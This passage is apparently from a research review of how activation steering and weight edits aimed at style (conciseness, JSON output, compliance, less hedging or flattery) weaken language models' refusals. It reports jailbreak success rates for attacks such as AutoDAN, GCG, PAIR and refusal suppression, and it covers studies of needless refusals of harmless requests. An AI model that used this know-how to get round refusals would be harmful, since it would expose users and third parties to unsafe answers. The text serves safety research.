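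Xu and Sheng did not test why the style disappears. Measuring *a* on harmful requests would help, because a large value would be evidence against the second explanation. Under either explanation, the edited models stayed safe partly because the edit had little effect when they refused. This is not a drawback for an edit meant to shorten responses, because the plain refusal is already short.

### A vector for shorter answers

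Li and Kasneci mostly steered models towards behaviours such as power-seeking. In an appendix, they tested a conciseness vector, which mainly changes the length of answers and is further from refusal in meaning than those behaviours are. They added it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a multiplier of 1 and measured unsafe answers on JailbreakBench without a jailbreak and with each of six jailbreaks.

Three of the jailbreaks use fixed wording. Prefix injection tells the model how to begin its answer, refusal suppression forbids apologies and disclaimers, and AIM assigns the model a persona. The other three are automated searches. GCG looks for a string of characters to attach to the request, AutoDAN looks for a readable prompt, and PAIR repeatedly revises the request based on the model's answers.

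The table shows the unedited model's unsafe-answer rate and the change in percentage points after steering. The last column averages the changes from Li and Kasneci's three main vectors, for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), at the same multiplier.

| Condition | Unedited model | Conciseness vector | Three main vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 2.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
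| Prefix injection | 15.0% | +14.4 | +6.0 |
| Refusal suppression | 28.8% | +3.4 | +24.1 |
| AIM | 32.3% | +22.0 | +15.4 |
| GCG | 37.9% | −20.9 | +5.6 |
| PAIR | 11.0% | +9.2 | +5.5 |
| AutoDAN | 44.4% | +26.1 | +16.2 |
| Mean | 24.5% | +8.0 | +10.5 |

Without a jailbreak, the rate rose by about two points, much as it did after Xu and Sheng's edits. The two studies' results differ only under jailbreaks. The conciseness vector raised AutoDAN's success rate on harmful requests from 44% to about 70% and nearly doubled that of prefix injection.

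In five of the seven conditions, the conciseness vector did more damage than the three main vectors did on average, even though those vectors concern behaviours that sound far more dangerous than brevity. The comparison is approximate, because a multiplier of 1 may not mean the same strength for different vectors. Still, a developer could not have predicted this much harm from the vector's subject.

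Refusal suppression helped the three main vectors most and the conciseness vector hardly at all. Perhaps a prompt that forbids apologies and disclaimers already removes much of what a conciseness vector would remove. Li and Kasneci do not examine this explanation.

The rate of false refusals barely changed, so a developer who monitored only complaints about needless refusals would not have noticed the damage. The rate fell from 0.5% to zero on everyday instructions and stayed at 1.2% on the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Both rates had almost no room to fall because the unedited model refused so few harmless requests.

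The answers did become shorter. Li and Kasneci report a drop of 10.69 in length but give no unit, so the answers could have lost a few words or most of their text. This makes it hard to judge whether a weaker edit would have shortened them enough for a developer's purposes, or how much damage it would have done.

### Why did GCG work less well?

The fall under GCG lowers the average considerably. The mean rise across the other six conditions is 12.9 points, which would be the fairer figure if GCG failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

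One such reason would be that the attacks were out of date. GCG tailors a string of characters to a particular model, and the string may depend on fine details of that model's activations. If Li and Kasneci ran the search on the unedited model and reused the strings after steering, some might have stopped working only because the activations had changed. A real attacker could rerun the search on the steered model. Li and Kasneci call GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR adaptive attacks, but they do not state whether they re-optimised the prompts against each steered model.

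Their other results suggest that staleness is not the whole explanation. The three main vectors also changed the activations, yet each one raised GCG's success rate, by 4.7 to 7.0 points. The average rise was larger on the other two models, at 16.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 12.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. If any sizeable change in activations stopped the strings from working, these vectors should have lowered GCG's success rate.

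When Li and Kasneci also subtracted the three main vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell by an average of 19.5 points, almost as much as with the conciseness vector. But refusal suppression, AIM and AutoDAN also became less successful, by roughly 10 to 13 points each, which suggests the model had become harder to jailbreak in general. With the conciseness vector, every attack except GCG became more successful.

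The brevity vector might interfere with GCG specifically. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin by eagerly agreeing to help, and the vector may suppress such openings. But prefix injection also depends on how the answer opens, and the vector made that attack more successful, which counts against this explanation. Running the GCG search again on the steered model would show how much of the fall in GCG's success remains.

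The AutoDAN and PAIR attacks, which became more successful, may also have used stale prompts. If so, an attacker who adapted the prompts to the steered model could probably succeed more often than measured, and the rises of 26.1 and 9.2 points would understate the danger.

### Why the weight edits look safer

Xu and Sheng found no rise under jailbreaks on Llama-2 because its rate was already 92%, which left little room for one. Llama-3's rate had ample room to rise, so the averaging over styles is a more plausible explanation for the result on that model. A large rise from the concise edit could disappear in the average if other styles lowered the rate. With eight styles, a rise of 14 points from one and a fall of 2 points from each of the others would leave the average unchanged.

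The two studies could also differ because they used different editing methods. A weight edit that multiplies what the model already writes may have little effect when the model is on the verge of refusing, while a steering vector applies the same push to every request. As in the earlier threshold example, that push would matter more under a jailbreak than on a direct request, which fits the studies' agreement on direct requests and disagreement on jailbreaks.

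The choice of model probably matters too, but adding vectors can also weaken refusals in Llama models. With Li and Kasneci's three main vectors, the average unsafe-answer rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.5% to 12.5%. The choice of jailbreaks may matter more. In the conciseness test, the rise ranged from 3.4 to 22.0 points depending on which fixed-wording jailbreak was used, so two teams could edit the same model in the same way and reach different conclusions because they picked different jailbreaks.

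Both studies induced a style rather than directly suppressing a habit. For length, this makes little practical difference, because making a model more concise makes it less wordy. Inducing a style and suppressing a habit may still affect refusals differently. A wordy chat model presumably produces a large component along the verbose direction in most of its answers, including refusals. A weight edit that suppresses this direction would then have a much larger component to act on than one that amplifies a rare style such as rap. Xu and Sheng's low rates may therefore understate how much suppressing an ingrained habit would affect refusals.

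Neither study reports the cosine between its length vector and the refusal direction, which would be the most useful number for comparing them. Li and colleagues fitted a line relating a vector's cosine with the refusal direction to its effect under prefix injection, which gives a rough idea of how small an overlap would be enough to weaken refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine went with a rise of about 12.5 points in the unsafe-answer rate per unit of multiplier. If the line applied to the conciseness vector and passed through zero, a cosine of about −0.12 would account for the 14.4-point rise.

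That line became steeper as the models grew, from 12.5 points per 0.1 of cosine at 7 billion parameters to about 19 at 32 billion. All three studies tested the safety of style and format edits on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. If the trend holds in other model families, the same overlap could weaken refusals more in a larger model.

### Steering towards JSON

JSON is an output format with no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues built their vector from 400 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked for JSON, and applied it at one layer in each of three models. On 100 new prompts that called for JSON, the share of answers that were valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 63% to 69% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 69% to 81% for Gemma-7B.

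The edit has no fixed multiplier. If u is the JSON direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average component along u on prompts that ask for JSON, the edit replaces h with

h + (z − h·u)u

The method sets each token's component to z, whatever it was before. If z is 9, for example, the method adds 7 to a component of 2 and leaves a component of 9 unchanged. It resembles the method Marshall and colleagues recommend instead of plain ablation, and it should reduce the risk of pushing activations outside their normal range. Some risk remains because Xiong and colleagues measured z at the last token of the prompt, and that value may be unusual at other tokens.

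The edit weakened refusals anyway. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, it raised Llama-2's unsafe-answer rate from 0% to 11.5% without any jailbreak. Under CoP, an automated attack that combines several persuasive strategies, the rate rose from 77% to 88.75% on Llama-2 and also rose on Gemma-7B, to 90.3%. Two other automated attacks, tried on Llama-2 with only 50 requests, succeeded slightly more often. PAIR's success rate rose from 10% to 14%, and that of TAP, which tries many variants of a prompt and drops the weak ones, rose from 20% to 26%.

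Xiong and colleagues ran all three attacks against the steered model, and each attack revises its prompts in response to the model's answers. The results therefore cannot be explained by prompts developed against the unsteered model. The attacker could send prompts and read answers but could not see or alter the steering.

They also counted refusals on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Two classifiers judged the answers. The table includes their second vector, which is meant to make the model more compliant.

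| Model | Classifier | Unedited | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | First | 85% | 75% | 79% |
| | Second | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First | 25% | 23% | 11% |
| | Second | 86% | 83% | 30% |
| Gemma-7B | First | 85% | 70% | 53% |
| | Second | 90% | 85% | 68% |

With the JSON vector, the refusal rate fell in all six rows. The drop was only 3 to 5 points by the second classifier's count. It was up to 15 points by the first's, but that count may overstate the drop by missing refusals written in JSON, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

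The cause is uncertain too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* linked weaker refusals to an answer format imposed by the prompt alone, so JSON output might weaken refusals whether it came from steering or a prompt. To test this, Xiong and colleagues would have needed to run their safety tests on an unsteered model prompted to answer in JSON. A random vector would be another useful comparison. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, a study of activation steering across several model families, random vectors alone raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Llama-2's rise to 11.5% falls within that range.

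These rates come from the preprint of February 2026. For the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML later that year, Xiong and colleagues added vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. They also softened their conclusion that harmless-looking steering "systematically erodes" a model's safety margin, writing in the later abstract that it "can erode" that margin.

### A vector for compliance

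The compliance vector weakened refusals more, as expected, since it opposes refusal. Xiong and colleagues built it by pairing 100 harmless instructions with openings that either agreed or refused to help, and applied it at nine layers. As intended, it reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 9% to 6% on Llama-2, from 2% to 0% on Llama-3 and from 18% to 1% on Gemma.

On Llama-3, the two-point gain on harmless requests came with a rise in unsafe answers on HarmBench from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak. With the CoP jailbreak, the rate rose from 73% to 93% on Llama-3 and from 77% to 95% on Llama-2. On Llama-2, the success rate also rose from 10% to 20% for PAIR and from 20% to 34% for TAP.

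This damage was at least partly deliberate. To choose the multiplier, Xiong and colleagues plotted the quality of answers to harmless questions alongside the refusal rate on 100 harmful ones. They looked for a setting with good answers and few refusals, and chose about 1.3. A developer who tuned the vector on harmless requests alone might have settled on a weaker edit.

The damage also depended on the examples used to build the vector. In a small follow-up on Llama-3, Xiong and colleagues replaced half of the harmless instructions with harmful requests, pairing the harmless ones with agreement and the harmful ones with refusal. With the resulting vector, the unsafe-answer rate on HarmBench was 5%, compared with 4% for the unedited model and 36% for the original compliance vector in the same set of runs. Under CoP, the rate was 76%, close to the unedited model's 73%. The model still refused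 only 1% of harmless requests.

This mixed vector pushes the model to distinguish more sharply between harmless and harmful requests, rather than to agree more in general. A format vector has no equivalent distinction to sharpen, since a developer who wants JSON wants it for every answer. Xiong and colleagues did not try the approach on the JSON vector.

### The first tokens of a JSON answer

Xiong and colleagues attribute both vectors' effects to changes in the first few tokens. To test this with the same harmful answers for every model, they had another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, respond to the HarmBench requests and kept the 125 responses that a classifier judged harmful. They then fed each response token by token to the steered and unsteered models and compared the probabilities the two assigned to each next token. They repeated the comparison with answers to harmless Alpaca questions.

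Their explanation predicts the peak in the first few tokens, but for the JSON vector, a change of format alone would produce much the same curve. The steered model is likely to begin an answer with a bracket and the unsteered model with a word, so their predictions differ sharply at the first token. If the supplied response is ordinary prose, both models are soon continuing the same several words of prose, and their predictions would converge even if the vector had no effect on safety.

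The comparison with harmless answers is better evidence. If the vector changed only the format, the early difference should peak about as high for harmless answers as for harmful ones. Xiong and colleagues report that it was especially large for harmful prompts, which suggests that the vector also changed something specific to those answers. That is most likely the refusal, because the unsteered model would nearly always open with one on a harmful request and almost never on a harmless question.

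A more direct measurement would be the total probability of refusal openings, such as "I cannot", before and after steering. For a model steered toward JSON, the total would also have to include refusals inside the brackets, since a response that opens with a bracket can still be a refusal.

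## Does suppressing hedging, disclaimers or flattery weaken refusals?

No published study seems to have suppressed hedging or disclaimers with activation editing and then measured refusals of harmful requests. The closest experiments changed how much doubt a model expressed about trivia, or made models refuse fewer harmless requests. Researchers have studied flattery more directly, but mostly by increasing it. The results suggest that removing disclaimers is more likely to weaken refusals than removing hedges is, and that removing flattery may even strengthen refusals.

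### One question, five cautious responses

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take a double dose of my sleeping tablets tonight?" The user might be tired or might be at risk of suicide, and the model doesn't know which tablets they have. A cautious model could respond in at least five ways, and real answers often combine several.

| Response | Invented example | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic hedge | "That will probably leave you drowsy tomorrow." | The claim sounds certain |
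| Disclaimer | "Ask a pharmacist before you change your dose." | The user gets no reminder to check |
| Moralising caveat | "You shouldn't rely on pills to fall asleep." | The answer stops lecturing |
| Partial answer | Explains the risks but gives no maximum dose | The model states a maximum dose |
| Refusal | "I can't advise you on that." | The model answers the question |

Removing the moralising caveat changes only the style, but turning the partial answer or the refusal into a full answer gives the user more information, which is less safe if the user is at risk.

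Hedges and disclaimers are harder to classify. Dropping "probably" does no harm if the claim is nearly certain, but it misleads the user if the claim is a guess. A reminder to see a doctor at the end of every answer is mostly habit, whereas a warning not to combine the tablets with alcohol could save a life. A single steering vector for disclaimers would probably weaken both.

Disclaimers can also appear alongside formatting. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early model's answer is a single plain sentence, while the richer one has headings, lists and bold text, and ends by suggesting seeing a clinician if the problem persists. A vector built from pairs like this would capture both the disclaimer and the formatting, so an edit meant to produce plainer text could remove both.

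### When a limited answer is the safety behaviour

Counting refusals works best for models that either answer fully or refuse. OpenAI moved away from that pattern in August 2025, when it introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. Its earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request, while safe-completion training scores the answer. It penalizes answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. The model can therefore respond to an ambiguous request with general information and leave out the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative.

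For the question about sleeping tablets, the safe completion might be the partial answer from the table and advice to call a pharmacist. An edit that suppresses caveats could turn it into the maximum dose alone. The refusal count would not change, because neither answer is a refusal.

Suppose a model receives 100 borderline medical questions. Before the edit, it refuses 20, gives limited answers to 50 and answers 30 in full. After the edit, it still refuses 20 but gives 15 limited answers and 65 full ones. The refusal rate is 20% both times, but 35 answers now include details that the model previously withheld.

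Some of the automated judges in steering studies would miss this change. For harmless prompts, the judge that Li and Kasneci use counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, so it would label the limited and full answers the same. The judge that Li and colleagues use for harmful requests is better suited to detecting the change, because it is instructed to ignore affirmations and disclaimers and check whether the response contains actionable harmful details. But a question about sleeping tablets could easily end up in a set of harmless prompts, where nobody runs that check.

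The models in the steering experiments described below all came out before August 2025. They sometimes give limited answers, but a model trained on safe completions would presumably give more of them, so suppressing its caveats could do more damage.

### Why disclaimers and refusals may overlap

Refusals and caveats share some wording. To fit their method for repairing steering vectors, Li and Kasneci compiled a list of tokens that signal refusal, using the most frequent tokens in the unedited models' refusals. The list for Qwen2.5 contains "sorry", "cannot" and "assist", but also "illegal", "ethical", "avoid" and "instead", which are just as typical of moralising caveats. An edit that made those words less likely could interfere with refusals as well as caveats.

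The list for Llama-3.1 includes "cannot", "provide" and "request" but none of the moral vocabulary, so the overlap may vary between models. Neither list contains common hedges such as "probably" or "might".

This overlap matters more if the refusal direction partly encodes phrasing, as Labunets's results suggest.

Preference training may also link these behaviours, because it scores each answer as a whole. If raters or guidelines favour caution on sensitive topics, training could reinforce disclaimers, partial answers and refusals together. This argument is weaker for hedges, because the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave answers to factual questions lower scores when they admitted doubt.

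A developer can create an overlap by accident when choosing the contrasting pairs. Suppose each pair consists of a cautious answer and a direct answer to the same sensitive question, and some of the cautious answers are refusals. If p is the share of pairs that contain a refusal, the steering vector is

v = (1 − p)c + pq

where c is the average difference for pairs in which the cautious answer is merely caveated, and q is the average difference for pairs in which it is a refusal.

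Refusing is a bigger change than adding a caveat, so q may be much longer than c. Suppose c has length 1, q has length 3, and they are at right angles. If a fifth of the pairs contain refusals, the parts of v along c and q have lengths 0.8 and 0.6, and v has a cosine of 0.6 with q. Subtracting this "disclaimer" vector would push strongly against refusal, even though four fifths of the pairs contained no refusal. The developer could avoid this by checking the cautious answers and discarding the refusals, but partial refusals would be harder to spot.

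### Why hedging may be separate

Hedging about a fact reflects uncertainty about the answer, but a model may refuse a harmful request that it could answer accurately. Although both behaviours can produce sentences such as "I can't tell you that", they have different causes, so they need not depend on the same activation direction.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction that controls how much uncertainty a model expresses. They define expressed uncertainty by its effect on a listener. If a model responds with utterance U in context C, the uncertainty it expresses about a claim P is

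1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr is the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the response. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore expresses more uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model estimates the score.

Ji and colleagues took questions from three trivia datasets and ranked them by how uncertain the model's answers sounded. For each layer, they averaged the last-token activations for the questions with the most uncertain answers and subtracted the average for those with the most certain answers. Adding the resulting direction made Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B express more uncertainty, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction from one dataset also worked on the other two. Scaling the direction by the same multiplier had less effect on Qwen, which the researchers attribute to its larger activations.

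A developer could therefore suppress hedging by subtracting this direction. It comes from trivia questions, so it should reflect few safety refusals. But it does seem to reflect another way of declining to answer, since "I don't know" counts as highly uncertain.

The effect of strengthening the direction supports this. Ji and colleagues used the direction to make the models' wording better match their actual uncertainty, estimated from how much repeated answers to the same question differed in meaning. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

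| Model | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confident wrong answers | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| | Correct answers | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| | Declined to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Confident wrong answers | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| | Correct answers | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| | Declined to answer | 7.8% | 21.2% |

Ji and colleagues call the last outcome the refusal rate, but it counts factual questions the model declined to answer, not harmful requests it refused. The rise is evidence that hedging is linked to declining factual questions, but it doesn't show whether either is linked to safety refusals.

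*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives some reason for concern, because adding even the direction for lack-of-ability refusals made the model refuse harmful requests more often. If subtracting that direction has the opposite effect, and if "I don't know" resembles a refusal for lack of ability, suppressing hedges could weaken safety refusals a little. Measuring the cosine between the hedging and refusal directions would be a quick first check, since both come from simple averages of activations.

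Suppressing hedges has a drawback even if refusals survive. Before the intervention, Llama's average score for expressed uncertainty was 0.49 on incorrect answers and 0.17 on correct ones, so its hedges gave users some indication of when to be sceptical. Without them, a wrong claim about a drug dose would sound as confident as a right one, and a refusal test would not detect the problem.

### Disclaimers without refusals, and refusals without disclaimers

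A model can include a disclaimer without refusing, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. They asked Qwen2.5-14B how to make and distribute counterfeit money. When they combined steering towards sycophancy with prefix injection, the model gave instructions and then added that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties.

In the other example, they used refusal suppression, the jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, on the unsteered model. The model still declined without apologizing, stating that counterfeiting is illegal and that giving guidance would be unethical. So a refusal can survive without its usual opening, although this one relied entirely on moral language that an edit against lecturing might remove.

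Refusal suppression, a prompt that bans disclaimers, also offers a rough test of removing them without an edit. In Li and Kasneci's tests, it greatly raised the unsafe-answer rate of the unedited Qwen2.5-7B. But the prompt also bans words that models commonly use to refuse, so the ban on disclaimers may account for little of the increase.

### Steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests

Needless refusals are another habit developers want to suppress. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering can reduce them without weakening refusals of harmful requests. In one of their examples, a user wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and the unsteered model refuses because the request sounds dangerous.

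They evaluate the side effects of steering under three headings:

- *General specificity* means that the model remains fluent and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.
- *Control specificity* means that steering preserves behaviours closely related to the target. In this case, the model should still refuse plainly worded harmful requests.
- *Robust specificity* means that those related behaviours also survive a change in the kind of prompt, such as the addition of a jailbreak.

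An edit that suppresses disclaimers would need to preserve related behaviours such as refusals of harmful requests, necessary warnings and limited answers.

Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four models. Three add a vector derived from a difference of averages, a classifier trained on activations, or direct training on compliant answers. The fourth combines the classifier and direct-training approaches and scales the vector according to the activations. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for false refusals and another for true refusals, removes some or all of the overlap from the first, and ablates what remains of it.

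They tried to protect true refusals in all five methods. Partial orthogonalisation does this by design. For the four vector methods, they included refusals of harmful requests among the responses that the vector should encourage. They also tested these four methods without those examples and found similar results.

The table shows the results with this protection in place. The safety score is 1 minus a harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, so higher is safer. Each range covers the five methods.

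| Model | Plain requests: before | Change | Jailbreaks: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

On plain requests, most changes in safety scores were small, and some were improvements. Under jailbreaks, safety scores fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The largest drop was from 0.55 to 0.25, in Llama-3.1-8B with the classifier's vector. The tests combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, so a single effective jailbreak is unlikely to explain the pattern.

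Goyal and Daumé's tuning method helps explain the difference between the two tests. They chose the multiplier and the point of intervention that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. This favoured edits that preserved refusals of plain harmful requests, but the tuning prompts included no jailbreaks. A developer who tuned only for fewer disclaimers would not be selecting for refusals of even plain harmful requests.

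General damage to the models is a poor explanation for the fall in safety. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and fluency mostly stayed close to their starting values. The main exception was the directly trained vector on Qwen2.5-7B, which lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33, but that edit caused the smallest fall in safety under jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé offer a geometric explanation. They projected activations from layer 20 onto the two dimensions along which the activations varied most. In this projection, harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that encourages compliance with harmless-looking requests can therefore affect jailbroken ones too. The projection discards most of the information in the activations, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it.

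The edits achieved their purpose, raising the compliance rate by 4 to 32 percentage points on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. However, Goyal and Daumé count a response as compliant if it lacks a typical refusal phrase, so some of the gain could come from responses that still declined the request but no longer included an apology.

The methods that most reduced needless refusals often caused the largest losses under jailbreaks, but across models, a larger benefit did not reliably mean a larger loss. Llama-3.2-3B gained up to 32 points on PHTest and lost at most 15 under jailbreaks, while Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 10 and lost up to 30.

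Like Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector, these edits target refusal directly, so they probably weaken refusals more than an edit against hedging would. The results are more relevant to edits against disclaimers and moralising, particularly if the developer's contrasting pairs include refusals. Even partial orthogonalisation, which removes overlap with true refusals, lowered safety under jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points.

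### Adding and subtracting flattery

Researchers have tested sycophancy vectors, but mostly to increase flattery rather than reduce it. Li and Kasneci added one to Qwen2.5-7B with a multiplier of 1, and the mean unsafe-answer rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, from 24.5% to 35.1%. The increase was only 0.8 points without a jailbreak, but 13.4 under prefix injection, 15.8 under refusal suppression and 22.0 under AutoDAN.

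The vector barely made the model more sycophantic. GPT-4o rated the sycophancy of its open-ended answers on a ten-point scale, and the average rose from 3.377 to 3.424. The increase was possibly this small because the method builds vectors from multiple-choice answers, which can agree with a user but can't contain a compliment, so the vector may capture little of what makes prose flattering. The vector still made the model much less safe, which suggests that something in it other than visible flattery caused the harm. Subtracting the same vector might also change refusals without making answers noticeably less flattering.

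Li and Kasneci did not subtract the sycophancy vector, but Li and colleagues did in their earlier study of six models. At a multiplier of −1.5, their vectors had roughly the opposite effect on safety from that at +1.5, so those that had raised the unsafe-answer rate, such as sycophancy, now tended to lower it. This supports the earlier prediction, based on cosines, that suppressing flattery should strengthen refusals. The improvement can only be small where a model already gives few unsafe answers.

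Li and Kasneci's results for Llama-3.1-8B, which was not among those six models, suggest that this symmetry is unreliable. Subtracting vectors could weaken that model's refusals too. They tested their three main vectors on it, for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility, but not sycophancy. The table gives the average change in the unsafe-answer rate, in percentage points.

| Multiplier | No jailbreak | Refusal suppression | AIM | AutoDAN |
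|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.3 | +13.2 | +19.0 | +23.6 |
| −1 | −0.4 | +6.8 | +2.8 | +12.7 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| +1 | +8.0 | +26.5 | +1.0 | +14.3 |

Large edits may push activations outside their normal range, which would explain the damage in both directions. The small changes at −0.5 fit this explanation. The unedited model's average unsafe-answer rate was only 1.5%, so subtraction could lower it only slightly but could raise it a lot.

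Strengthening refusals can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, subtracting the corrigibility vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's false refusal rate by about 6 points. Subtracting either of the other two vectors changed it by about a point or less. It is therefore uncertain whether a less flattering model would refuse more harmless requests, and testing this would require the sycophancy vector itself.

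### Habits that push in opposite directions

The evidence so far suggests that suppressing disclaimers may weaken refusals, while suppressing flattery may strengthen them. Suppressing hedging probably has a smaller effect, which could be close to zero. A developer who wants a blunt model might suppress all three, and the effects could partly cancel out.

The threshold from the earlier invented examples shows why this could be misleading. A model refuses when its refusal component is above 4, and a jailbroken request starts at 6. Suppose suppressing disclaimers lowers the component by 3 and suppressing flattery raises it by 2. With both edits, the component is 5, so the model still refuses. If the developer later removes only the flattery edit because users complain that the model has become cold, the component falls to 3 and the model answers the request.

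## Does the harm come from the style, the direction or the method?

Li and Kasneci's conciseness vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe-answer rate by eight points on average, and the increase has at least three possible causes. It may come from the style itself, if a model that answers briefly has less room to refuse. It may come from the direction, if this vector overlaps with refusal and another vector for brevity would not. Or it may come from the method, if adding any vector of that magnitude disturbs the model.

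Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the style causes the harm, a developer could train the model to refuse in the new style. If the direction causes it, a cleaner vector might help. If the method causes it, the developer needs a weaker edit or another way to change the style. The table shows the results to expect if each cause acted alone.

| Explanation | Random vector of the same length | Same vector, subtracted | Same style from a prompt |
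|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Little harm | Opposite effect | Similar harm |
| Direction | Little harm on average | Opposite effect | Possibly no harm |
| Method | Similar harm | Similar harm | No harm |

### Random vectors also weaken refusals

*The Rogue Scalpel* reports the experiment in the table's first column. The researchers drew 1,000 random directions and added them, one at a time, to the residual stream halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They scaled each push to the size of the model's own activations. If µ is the average length of an activation at the edited layer and v is a random vector of length 1, the edit replaces h with

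h + cµv

They set c to 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for the other two models. At these settings, the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed.

The researchers gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, without using a jailbreak. None of the models gave an unsafe answer without steering. When steered with a random vector, Llama gave unsafe answers 4.6% of the time on average, and Qwen 3.8%. The range of 1% to 13% mentioned earlier comes from the version of *The Rogue Scalpel* presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and reflects differences between models and requests. Llama's rate was 13% for requests involving fraud or deception, but 0.1% for those involving sexual content or economic harm.

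The first preprint gave a range of 2% to 27%. The later version does not explain the change, but weaker steering could be the reason, since the rate depends heavily on c. In a separate test with one harmful request, Llama's rate reached 18% at c = 2. Falcon's peaked at 3% at c = 0.75 and then fell, because stronger steering made its answers incoherent and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. People checked 100 of the judge's "unsafe" labels and agreed with 94.

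A random vector barely overlaps with the refusal direction, so the earlier arithmetic for addition predicts almost no change in refusals. But a large push also makes the activation longer, and models such as Llama rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. If an activation has length 1 and the push has length 0.75 at right angles to it, the result has length

√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25

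Rescaling then shrinks every original component, including the refusal component, to 1/1.25, or 80%, of its former size. In the invented example where the model refuses above 4, the refusal component falls from 8 to 6.4 for a plain harmful request and from 6 to 4.8 for a jailbroken one, so the model still refuses both. With c = 2, the components shrink to about 45% of their former size, which puts both requests below the refusal threshold.

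*The Rogue Scalpel* does not test this account, which is also incomplete. If shrinkage were the only cause, every random vector of a given length would weaken refusals of the same requests. In the experiments, a vector that produced an unsafe answer to one kind of request was at most slightly more likely than usual to do so for another kind.

Random steering weakened Llama's refusals most when applied at layer 16 of 32, and much less in later layers. The researchers infer that the steering interferes while the model is still forming a refusal, rather than cancelling a finished refusal signal.

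### Features with harmless labels

The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a long list of learned features. For an activation x, it computes

z = TopK(Wₑᵀx)

x̂ = W_d z

The list z has many more entries than x, but TopK sets all except the k largest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to respond to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. A developer can strengthen a concept by adding the matching column of W_d to the residual stream.

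The autoencoder came from the interpretability company Goodfire. Steering with 1,000 of its features at c = 0.75 produced an average unsafe-answer rate of 4.6%, the same as with random vectors. This comparison makes the features look slightly safer, because the researchers added them at layer 19, where steering does less damage than at layer 16. When they used the same layer and strength for both, on a single harmful request, the features' rate was one to four percentage points higher. On average, most of the damage would have occurred with a random vector of the same length.

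Individual features differed widely from the average. Of the 1,000 features, 817 led to an unsafe answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 to at least five. The most damaging feature led to unsafe answers to 35 requests. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance on each request, a count of 35 would be almost impossible even among 1,000 features, so the choice of direction matters.

The automatic label for that feature is "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility", which covers words such as "might" and "may". So strengthening a feature associated with hedging weakened refusals of about a third of the harmful requests. A developer who wants less hedging would subtract the feature instead, but *The Rogue Scalpel* does not report how that affects refusals.

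Another damaging feature is labelled "providing a list of options", which describes a format. A third, "brand identity", weakened refusals even when the researchers applied it through Goodfire's public interface at the default strength. In some of these cases, the model opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful answer.

Overlap with the usual refusal direction does not explain these results. The researchers computed the cosine between that direction and each of the 30 most damaging features, and the average was 0.027. For the hedging feature, the cosine was 0.005, smaller than the 0.016 typical of two random directions in a space of that size. They conclude that the features interfere with refusal in a more complicated way. However, they tested only one refusal direction, so the features may overlap with another.

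### Overlap predicts the effect of trait vectors

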